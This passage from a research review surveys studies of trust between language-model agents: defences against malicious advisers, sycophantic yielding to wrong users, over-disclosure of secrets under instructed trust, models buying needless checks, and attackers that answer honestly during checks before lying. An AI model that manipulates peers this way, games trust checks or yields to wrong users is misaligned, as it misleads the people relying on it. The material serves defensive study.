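They suggest that training models to please users may have caused this. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) points to another possible cause, which is that models may learn from human writing to presume that statements are true. The adviser experiment tested neither explanation. Its prompts told agents to reply with only their choice, so the request for a rating may have been the first thing that made them evaluate the advice explicitly.

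### A warning and a Bayesian wrapper

Robinson and colleagues tried two remedies. One was a warning in the prompt that the recommendation might be helpful or manipulative, and that the agent should follow it only if it believed it was correct. The other was a program around the model, or wrapper, which keeps the adviser's arguments away from the decision. It makes three separate queries:

1. One reads the advice and extracts only the action it recommends.
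2. One rates that action from −1 to 1 without seeing the advice.
3. One chooses an action without seeing either the advice or the rating.

The wrapper keeps a number λ, its belief that the adviser is helpful, which starts at 0.5. It treats a rating v as having probability (1 + v)/2 if the adviser is helpful and (1 − v)/2 if it is malicious. Bayes' rule then gives a new probability P that the adviser is helpful:

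P = λ(1 + v) / (λ(1 + v) + (1 − λ)(1 − v))

The wrapper moves only part of the way towards P, and less far when the rating is lukewarm:

new λ = λ + 0.5 × |v| × (P − λ)

Suppose the first rating is 0.8. The two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, so P is 0.9. The belief rises by 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.16, from 0.5 to 0.66. A rating of −0.8 would have lowered it to 0.34. In general, a first rating of v moves λ up or down from 0.5 by v²/4, so it can't take λ below 0.25 or above 0.75.

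If the advice differs from the agent's own choice, the wrapper follows it only when λ exceeds τ, an estimate of how often the agent succeeds alone. An agent with τ = 0.7 would therefore reject advice it had just rated at 0.8. A second rating of 0.8 would raise λ to 0.77 and change the decision, but the shopping and coding tasks involve only one choice each, and the results fit a belief that restarts at 0.5 every time. When Robinson and colleagues set τ to 0.2, which λ cannot fall below after one rating, agents with a malicious adviser solved none of these tasks.

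With τ set to each model's own success rate, the wrapper regained 36.4 points under malicious advice and lost 17.2 under helpful advice. The warning regained 18.1 and lost 15.6. Which remedy is worth using depends on how many advisers are malicious:

| Malicious advisers | No remedy | Warning | Wrapper | Ignoring all advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.1% | 75.5% | 73.9% | 71.2% |
| 25% | 76.0% | 68.8% | 72.2% | 71.2% |
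| 50% | 60.9% | 62.1% | 70.4% | 71.2% |
| 100% | 30.6% | 48.7% | 66.9% | 71.2% |

An unprotected agent does best until about a third of advisers are malicious. Beyond that, the wrapper does at most slightly better than ignoring advice, and it takes three queries instead of one. The warning is never the best option. These figures weight all failures equally, though, and an agent that would lose much more from a virus than from a missed bargain should give up its default trust at a lower share of malicious advisers.

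The wrapper gets no feedback on how its decisions turned out. It rates the adviser by the model's own opinion of the advice, much as the Bayesian agents judged a speaker by whether its claims were surprising. Good advice is most useful when the model's own choice is wrong, but the model may also misjudge the advice in those cases. In Sokoban, where models were worse at recognising bad moves, the warning protected them better than the wrapper did. Each tested adviser was either helpful or malicious throughout, so the experiment does not show how the wrapper would handle one that gave good advice first and lied later.

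### Better judgement or more suspicion

A remedy that makes agents reject more bad advice may improve their ability to tell good advice from bad, or it may only make them reject more advice of every kind. Signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, distinguishes these two effects.

Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, applied it to seven models. The pressure in their study comes from users, not from peers. They selected questions that a model consistently answered rightly or consistently answered wrongly, and a simulated user then urged it to change its answer. Let H be the share of wrong answers that the model gave up for the right one, and F the share of right answers that it gave up for a wrong one. The method calculates two quantities:

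d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A high d′ means the model gives way more readily when the user is right than when the user is wrong. A high c means it is reluctant to give way in either case.

Suppose an agent gives way to 90% of justified challenges and 50% of unjustified ones. Its d′ is 1.28 and its c is −0.64. If it becomes more suspicious of everybody and c rises by 1, it gives way to only 16% of unjustified challenges, but also only 61% of justified ones. A test that used only unjustified challenges would show a large improvement, even though d′ is still 1.28.

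The two GPT-6 models that Basta and colleagues tested had a d′ between 1.5 and 1.8. DeepSeek-V3.2 and three small Ministral models stayed below 0.9, and Llama 3.3 70B gave way at least 96% of the time whether the user was right or wrong. When the user cited a textbook that the model could not consult, five of the seven models gave way more readily, and four of them became worse at telling whether the user was right.

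The researchers also told three of the models to change an answer only for reasons that survived re-checking. This mostly raised c. When users claimed authority, Llama gave in to wrong users 11% of the time, down from 97%, but it also accepted correct users' answers only 38% of the time, down from 99%. GPT-6 Luna also gave in less to both, with no gain in d′. Only Llama got better at telling correct users from wrong ones, partly because it no longer agreed with nearly everything.

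Models may defer to users more than to other agents, so these numbers need not hold for peers. The same analysis works for the adviser experiment, however. Malicious advice can spoil only answers that the agent would have got right alone, and helpful advice can correct only answers that it would have got wrong. Dividing the changes in success by those totals gives approximate values of F and H for the two tasks with a single choice:

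| Task and remedy | Right answers that bad advice spoiled (F) | Wrong answers that good advice corrected (H) |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping, no remedy | 68% | 74% |
| Shopping, warning | 26% | 12% |
| Shopping, wrapper with τ at own success rate | 2% | 12% |
| Shopping, wrapper with τ = 0.5 | 14% | 79% |
| Code, no remedy | 39% | 95% |
| Code, warning | 38% | 78% |
| Code, wrapper with τ at own success rate | 5% | 50% |
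| Code, wrapper with τ = 0.5 | 18% | 100% |

Without a warning, agents in the shopping task barely distinguished good advice from bad, with a d′ of about 0.2. The warning made them reject both. In the coding task, agents already distinguished the two fairly well, and the warning made them reject some good advice without protecting them from bad advice.

The wrapper can improve discrimination. With τ at 0.5, it follows advice whenever the model rates the action above zero, and d′ in shopping rises to about 1.9. Setting τ to the agent's own success rate makes the wrapper more suspicious of all advice, which is why it loses so much good advice in these two tasks. But the lower setting does not work everywhere. With it, web navigators with a helpful adviser solved only 33% of their tasks, far fewer than they solved alone, and Robinson and colleagues do not explain why. The values of H rest on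 only about 20 wrong answers for each task type, so small differences between them mean little.

### Checks that change nothing

Agents can also be too suspicious of peers that have given them no reason for it. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured suspicion by how much agents would spend to check one another. Four agents each know one part of a password. An agent can spend a coin to see another agent's puzzle and solve it itself, or it can volunteer a complete password, which frees the group if it is right and kills the volunteer if it is wrong. If nobody volunteers, one agent dies at random.

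With no memory of earlier games, models made between 1.9 (GPT-5.4-mini) and 6.2 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) checks a game. Chen uses these figures as a baseline for measuring the effect of a partner's history, which "How language-model agents use a peer's track record" covers. Chen does not treat them as a measure of trust, since a model may check often because it is cautious about everything.

In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven models all the relevant probabilities and costs, so they could calculate exactly when a test was worth buying. In each of 74 scenarios, a model could pay to test one of two contributors before relying on their work. The test was not worth its price in 32 scenarios, yet Claude Sonnet 5 bought it in 29 of those and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. The seven models bought 108 needless tests in total, 61 of which could not have led to a better decision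 whatever the result. In one scenario, every model except GPT-5.6 Sol paid 0.30 for a test that reduced its expected loss by 0.046.

The way the researchers presented the choice may partly explain why these models checked too much and the agents with an adviser checked too little. Chu and Huang's prompts described how partners could fail and listed a test among the options. The agents with an adviser saw a confident argument and were not offered a test. A model's default trust may therefore depend on the wording of the task as well as on the model.

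### Trust assigned in a prompt

An operator can try to set an agent's trust by telling it whom to believe. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, using 1,488 interactions across 19 invented scenes, such as a manager guarding the password to a gold warehouse. In each interaction, one agent held sensitive information and another asked for it. They set trust at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. The prompts typically told the agent that it did not trust the other party at all for 0.1, and that it trusted the other party very much for 0.9.

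The table gives the share of interactions in which, by their measure, the agent disclosed more than the task required. It covers the main software framework they used:

| Model | Trust 0.1 | Trust 0.5 | Trust 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |

Xu and colleagues call this a trust-vulnerability paradox, in which trust helps agents work together but also leads them to reveal too much. The models are old, and the result is partly built into the design. The researchers define trust as acting through a gate that controls how strictly the agent refuses and a setting for how much detail it gives. If a higher trust level loosens the gate, disclosure must increase. They leave it to later work to measure how much the gate and the detail setting each contributed.

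The prompts for one scene raise the same doubt. As published, both the low-trust and high-trust versions express high trust, yet Llama-3-8B disclosed information in none of the low-trust runs and all of the high-trust runs. Either the published prompts are wrong or something other than the stated trust changed the model's behaviour.

Some prompts supply evidence along with the label. In one, the untrusted colleague has a record of abusing medical supplies, which is a good reason to refuse him more often. The averages rise with trust, but results in individual scenes do not always do so. In one scene, GPT disclosed in none of the runs at low trust, all of them at the middle level and half at high trust.

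The evidence that trust helps agents cooperate is even weaker. Xu and colleagues report success rates for Llama-3-8B (5%, 22% and 71%) that are identical to its disclosure rates. Their strict measure also counts any release of sensitive information as excessive. In one scene, however, the warehouse is on fire and the manager cannot move the gold alone, so giving an honest employee the password may be the right decision.

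Models tend to disclose more when their instructions tell them to trust more. In signal-detection terms, the instructed trust level shifts the response criterion, c. The experiment does not test whether agents can tell which peers deserve the information.

Splitting each secret among several agents, so that no single one could give it away, reduced Llama-3-8B's disclosure from 71% to 38% at high trust. At low trust, it raised disclosure from 5% to 15% because the extra exchanges between agents counted as slight exposure.

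### Permissions that follow trust

Another approach is to limit what a trusted peer can do. Shi, Du and colleagues, in *SoK: Trust-Authorization Mismatch in LLM Agent Interactions*, point out that systems usually fix an agent's permissions when it logs in, even if it later becomes unreliable. They propose dividing an estimate of trust by the risk of the requested action. The system would allow the action if the ratio is high, ask a human if it is moderate and refuse if it is low. A stranger might then read a public file but not delete a backup.

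*Trust-Gated Capability Control* (Nipu, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes a more detailed version. Its controller keeps five scores for each agent, which cover the accuracy of its information, its behaviour, its adherence to its role, and its social and institutional accountability. Each is a beta score in which old evidence fades and failures can count more than successes. Poor accuracy lowers the other four scores, and the overall score stays close to the lowest, so an agent cannot make up for false information by being cooperative. An agent keeps a permission only while its overall score and any scores required for that permission are above set thresholds. The controller recalculates the scores at every step.

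The test simulated one agent and used no language model. After 80 steps, the agent's accuracy fell from about 90% to 30% while it continued to behave cooperatively. The controller withdrew the agent's high-risk permission an average of 3.1 steps later.

That speed probably causes some false suspicion of honest agents. By Nipu and colleagues' formula, three steps would lower the accuracy score only from 0.75 to about 0.68, so the agent must already have been close to losing its permission. Two chance errors in a row would lower an honest agent's score just as far, and the paper does not report how often honest agents would lose permissions. It also assumes that some check detects each kind of failure. An enemy like Sobel's, which passes every check until it attacks, would keep its permissions until then.

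A receiving agent can sometimes avoid judging the sender. In an example from *PCM* (2026), one agent asks another to refund $120 and says that Alice has approved refunds of up to $200 for the order. The sender may be lying, an intruder may have manipulated it, or it may be reporting an approval that never happened. Under the proposed protocol, the message carries cryptographic evidence that someone other than the sender recorded the approval.

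A second study by Basta and colleagues suggests that models can use evidence from a third party. The models played customer-support agents who could change an account only if a system message confirmed the user's identity. Five of the seven models never made an unauthorized change, however hard the user pressed. One of the five was Llama, which had given up nearly every correct answer under similar pressure. An agent that relies on third-party evidence still needs a prior about whoever keeps the record, rather than the peer.

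## How language-model agents use a peer's track record

When agents work together repeatedly, a designer can put a peer's past answers into an agent's prompt. The beta model scores this record by a fixed rule, but a language model has no such rule, so it may ignore the record, misread it, or keep relying on it after the peer has changed.

### Asking a model whether it trusts a peer

A model's stated trust in a peer is a poor guide to what the model will do, although asking is the simplest way to measure trust. Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, paired copies of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3. They tried to build trust through three rounds of small talk, a scripted friendly conversation, or a prompt describing an existing relationship. They measured trust with an 18-question scale that psychologists use for close relationships,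 with investment games, and with attempts to change the model's answer to a contentious question.

Every way of building trust made the same persuasive message more effective. Across the conversations and prompts, trust stated in the questionnaire had either little correlation with behaviour or a strongly negative one. Small talk, for example, hardly changed DeepSeek-V3's questionnaire answers but made it especially easy to persuade. The partner had no record of good work, so an attacker may be able to skip the honest period that the theory of delayed betrayal assumes, although the models tested are old.

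An agent can also judge its partners correctly but gain little from it. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) studies repeated negotiations with a hidden adversary. After each game, agents rate one another using a beta score, a fixed rubric or their own criteria. The paper describes a gap between trust and agreement.

In Chen's password game, agents paid for fewer checks on a teammate once it had proved reliable. They increased their checks only after the teammate failed, returning towards the rate for a teammate with no history. The models were therefore responding to the teammate's record.

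### The reversal test

A model with a peer's track record in its prompt may do better for other reasons, such as reading its peers' current arguments. Reversing the peers' reliability separates the two explanations. Suppose one peer has always been right and another always wrong, but in the current round the first is wrong and the second is right. An agent that relies on the record will follow the wrong peer and lose accuracy, while an agent that judges only the current answers will do as well as before. Chu and Huang use a related method, comparing pairs of controlled histories to see whether a model's reliance changes with the evidence.

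Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, ran the reversal test on two small models, Qwen 2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B. Each model saw five past rounds and the current answers of two peers, one always right and one always wrong. The researchers trained the models by rewarding correct final answers. In some versions the peers showed only their current answers, and in others they also showed their reasoning. The researchers then reversed the peers, and in a separate test made both of them wrong:

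| Model and task | Peers show | Usual test | Peers reversed | Both peers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, maths | answers | 73.0% | 62.2% | 5.4% |
| Qwen, maths | reasoning | 86.5% | 81.1% | 48.7% |
| Llama, maths | answers | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.5% |
| Llama, maths | reasoning | 86.5% | 83.8% | 32.4% |
| Qwen, programming | answers | 75.7% | 67.6% | 12.2% |
| Qwen, programming | reasoning | 86.5% | 89.2% | 32.4% |
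| Llama, programming | answers | 59.5% | 51.4% | 5.4% |
| Llama, programming | reasoning | 83.8% | 85.1% | 20.3% |

The reversal lowered accuracy by an average of 4.7 points when peers showed only answers and 1.0 point when they showed reasoning. The percentages are consistent with test sets of 37 maths and 74 programming questions, so the largest fall, 10.8 points, would be four questions. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models had learned very little from the history.

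In the results with reasoning, Qwen was using its peers' current arguments. It solved 81.1% of the maths questions with reversed peers, compared with 64.9% when trained to work alone. Ignoring its peers therefore can't explain why the reversal didn't affect it.

Accuracy fell sharply when both peers were wrong. Given only their answers, Qwen solved 5.4% of the maths questions, far fewer than it solved alone. The training may partly explain this. On every training question, one of the two peers had been right, so a model could learn that one of the two answers was always correct, which amounts to a strong prior that somebody in the group was reliable.

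### Writing a profile of each peer first

Zhou and colleagues' remedy has two stages. The model first reads only the history and writes a profile of each peer. It then receives the profiles, the new question and the peers' new answers, but not the history. A convincing argument in the current round can't influence the profiles, because the model writes them before seeing it.

In the fullest version, the researchers also rewarded the model for naming the reliable peer in the first stage. When peers showed only answers, Qwen's accuracy rose from 73.0% to 81.1% in maths and from 75.7% to 89.2% in programming. When peers showed their reasoning, accuracy reached 100% in both. The same reward without separate stages lowered maths accuracy with answers only to 62.2%, because the model learned to guess the reliable peer from the current round.

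Larger models could use the method without training. In a harder test, one of four peers was always right and the other three argued persuasively for wrong answers. The history contained the peers' past answers but not the correct ones, so the model had to work out who had been right. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions from many subjects, all five models tested for this picked out the reliable peer at least 82% of the time. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, two small Qwen models did so only 40% to 53% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A model needs help most on subjects it struggles with, but on those subjects it is also least able to tell from the history which peer is reliable.

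The profile becomes a liability when the trusted peer turns wrong. The table shows accuracy on MMLU-Pro when peers gave only their answers and the profile took the form of a free summary:

| Model | No history | Profile, trusted peer right | Profile, trusted peer wrong | Betrayal rate at which the profile stops helping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.4% | 96.7% | 46.7% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 83.3% | 92.2% | 52.2% | 22% |
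| GPT-5-mini | 84.4% | 85.6% | 81.1% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.1% | 77.8% | 66.7% | 60% |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.0% | 85.6% | 62.2% | 67% |

The last column assumes that a model without the history does equally well in both cases, since it has no information about whether the peers have swapped. With the profile, Gemini 3 Flash answered 11 more of the 90 test questions correctly when the trusted peer was right and 34 fewer when the peer was wrong. The profile therefore stops helping if the trusted peer misleads on more than 24% of questions, or 11 / (11 + 34). GPT-5-mini gained one correct answer and lost three, too few to estimate its rate reliably.

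These rates suit a peer that goes wrong at random, not one that saves its betrayal for the question that matters most.

Zhou and colleagues tried having the model answer alone first and then take its own answer into the second stage. They report results on GPQA with all four peers wrong. With the profile version that names the most reliable peer, this remedy raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 35% to 55%, still below its accuracy without any history (72.5%) and far below its accuracy alone (90%). DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5-mini did slightly better with the remedy than without history, but each of these tests had only 40 questions.

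### Peers that have always agreed

*LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2025) introduced KAIROS, a benchmark that varies a peer's record more finely. The model first answers each question alone. It then gets the question again, along with a simulated quiz history and the answers of several peers. The peers' trust level is how often they agreed with the model in that history, and it is set to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. In the current round, each peer either supports or opposes the model's original answer.

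The results for Qwen2.5-14B show how a good record changes the effect of opposition:

| What the peers do now | What the model does | Record 0% | Record 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| support its right answer | keeps it | 95.4% | 99.2% |
| push a plausible wrong answer | keeps its right answer | 67.5% | 54.0% |
| push an implausible wrong answer | keeps its right answer | 73.6% | 51.2% |
| give the right answer | corrects its mistake | 67.1% | 72.5% |
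| repeat its mistake | corrects it anyway | 9.2% | 2.9% |

A peer's good record made the model more willing to change its answers. The model corrected slightly more of its mistakes but also abandoned many more right answers. The signal-detection measure d′, calculated from the third and fourth rows, falls from about 1.1 to 0.6, which means the model became less selective about when to change its answer.

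KAIROS defines trust in a peer as the peer's past agreement with the model, not its past accuracy. If a model was right on 60% of past questions, a peer that was right on all of them would have agreed with it only 60% of the time, while a peer that gave the same answers as the model, including the mistakes, would have agreed every time. The benchmark therefore shows that models give more weight to peers who have agreed with them, but it cannot show whether they reward accuracy. Favoring agreement also misled the Bayesian agents who judged speakers by their own expectations.

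This gives a dishonest peer an easy way to earn trust. It only has to predict the model's answers, not know the correct ones, and another copy of the same model could probably do that. The third row shows the effect of such an attack. Peers that had always agreed with the model made it give up 49% of its right answers for an implausible wrong one, compared with 26% for peers that had always disagreed.

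Song and colleagues tested only small models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Reinforcement learning on correct answers made these models more accurate, both alone and among peers, but often widened the gap between the two scores.

### Trust weights from warm-up questions

In the experiments described so far, the model itself had to judge the record. An operator who knows the answers to some questions can instead judge the record and tell each agent how much weight to give its peers. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, tested this defence on groups with one attacker that never changes its wrong answer.

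They describe the discussion with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which sociologists developed for human groups. In each round, an agent's new opinion is a mixture of three things:

new opinion = γ × original opinion + (1 − γ)α × current opinion + (1 − γ)(1 − α) × weighted average of peers' opinions

Here γ is the agent's attachment to its original opinion, and α is its reluctance to move from its current one. If γ is 0.2 and α is 0.5, the three parts have weights of 20%, 40% and 40%.

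Suppose every agent hears all the others, the honest agents start with the right answer, and the attacker never changes its answer. If the attacker has 20% of the total weight, the honest agents end up 29% of the way towards its answer. Cutting its weight to 5% reduces this to 9%. But if the honest agents have no attachment to their original opinions (γ = 0), they eventually adopt the attacker's answer completely, however small its weight, and trusting it less only delays this.

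Abedini and colleagues fitted this formula afterwards to the probabilities that agents reported over ten rounds; the language models did not calculate it themselves. The formula explained between 85% and 98% of the variation, depending on the model and task. The attacker's position also mattered, as the formula predicts. In groups of six, an attacker at the centre of a star-shaped network turned 65% of initially correct answers wrong, compared with 33% when everyone heard everyone.

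The operator first gives every agent ten warm-up questions and sets its weight to the square of its accuracy. An agent that gets 80% right has a weight of 0.64, and one that gets 50% right has a weight of 0.25, so squaring widens the gap between good and bad peers. Each message carries its sender's weight, and the prompt includes an instruction to treat these weights as the main factor in the agent's decision.

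This worked well against an attacker that gave wrong answers from the start. The researchers then let the attacker answer the warm-up questions correctly and begin lying afterwards. The figures are the share of initially correct answers that the attacker turned wrong:

| Model | No weights | Warm-up, attacker lies throughout | Warm-up, attacker lies only afterwards | Warm-up and later checks, attacker lies only afterwards |
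|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 49% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% | 17% |
| Average | 22% | 7% | 73% | 22% |

With fixed weights, a patient attacker did more than three times as much damage as it could have in a group that kept no record. For the last column, the operator also graded a random fifth of the later questions and adjusted the weights. This undid most of the harm, and Abedini and colleagues call it an effective countermeasure. But on average it only returned the groups to the 22% they would have had without weights, and three of the five models still did worse than that.

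For four models, using random checks without a warm-up and starting every agent at 0.5 reduced the damage from an attacker that always lied, but for MiniMax-M2.5 the damage rose from 10% to 16%. This version has no warm-up for an attacker to exploit, but the researchers report no test of it against an attacker that behaves well for a while and then switches.

The agents also seem to have misused the weights. When everyone in a group of six hears everyone else, an honest agent receives messages from four honest peers and the attacker. If each honest peer has a weight of 0.64, their combined weight is 2.56, compared with at most 1 for the attacker. Adding up the weights behind each answer, as the prompt instructed, would then have defeated the attacker. Yet the attacker's success rate with GPT-OSS-120B averaged 95% across three equally weighted network layouts, so it must have been at least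 85% in this one. Unless the honest agents failed more than half of the warm-up questions, they were probably following the highest-rated peer instead of adding. A program could do the addition for them, but that would not help agents in a star-shaped network whose only neighbour is the attacker.

An attacker may also tell the truth on every kind of question that the operator checks and lie about something else. *Σ-Mem* (2026) proposes keeping a separate record for each peer and type of task, because a peer that is good at mathematics may be bad at looking up facts. An attacker would then have to earn trust in the area where it plans to lie. However, each record would contain less evidence, so an honest peer would take longer to earn trust in each area.

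### Checking the current answer as well as the record

A track record cannot show that a peer has just started lying, but the peer's latest answer might. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines the record with the latest answer in a system for groups of agents that answer the same question and merge their answers.

When votes are weighted in proportion to reputation, a few trusted liars can outvote an honest majority. In one example, ten agents are asked for the centre of a circle. Seven honest agents give the correct answer, (3, −1), and three trusted liars answer (3, 1). The liars win if their combined weight is greater. With a weight of 0.9 each, they would outvote the seven honest agents if the honest agents' weights averaged less than about 0.39.

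MiniRep adjusts each agent's historical weight before counting its vote. It checks how far the other agents support the agent's answer, uses a small language model to judge whether the answer seems correct, and uses another program to look for signs of manipulation. It also limits the combined influence of agents that run on the same model. It then chooses seven of the ten agents and combines their answers by weight before updating their records.

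With three malicious agents among ten, MiniRep averaged 62.0% on competition mathematics across all types of attack, compared with 54.4% for the best alternative, a beta score. With no attack, MiniRep scored 66.8% and the best alternative, a simple majority vote, scored 59.3%. Both MiniRep's score and the best alternative score were about five points lower under attack, so MiniRep's lead probably comes mainly from judging individual answers better rather than from resisting attackers. On a programming task its average lead under attack was only 0.2 points, and on labelling emotions in text it led on one measure and trailed on another.

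Zhang and colleagues also tested attackers that build a reputation before lying. They give detailed results for eight such cases on the programming task, where MiniRep beat the best alternative in five, tied in two and lost in one. It averaged 81.3%, against 80.3% for whichever alternative did best in each case. These attacks did little damage to any good method; a majority vote alone scored 81% in one case. In mathematics, MiniRep beat every alternative under every attack on a group of seven strong and three weak agents, including attacks that began with honest work.

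The experiments left out debate. Every method combined the same stored answers, so the attackers could submit wrong answers but could not persuade anyone. In Abedini and colleagues' groups, a trusted attacker did its damage through persuasion. Such an attacker might win most of the honest agents over to its answer before a system like MiniRep counted the votes, and MiniRep would then treat their agreement as evidence in the attacker's favour.
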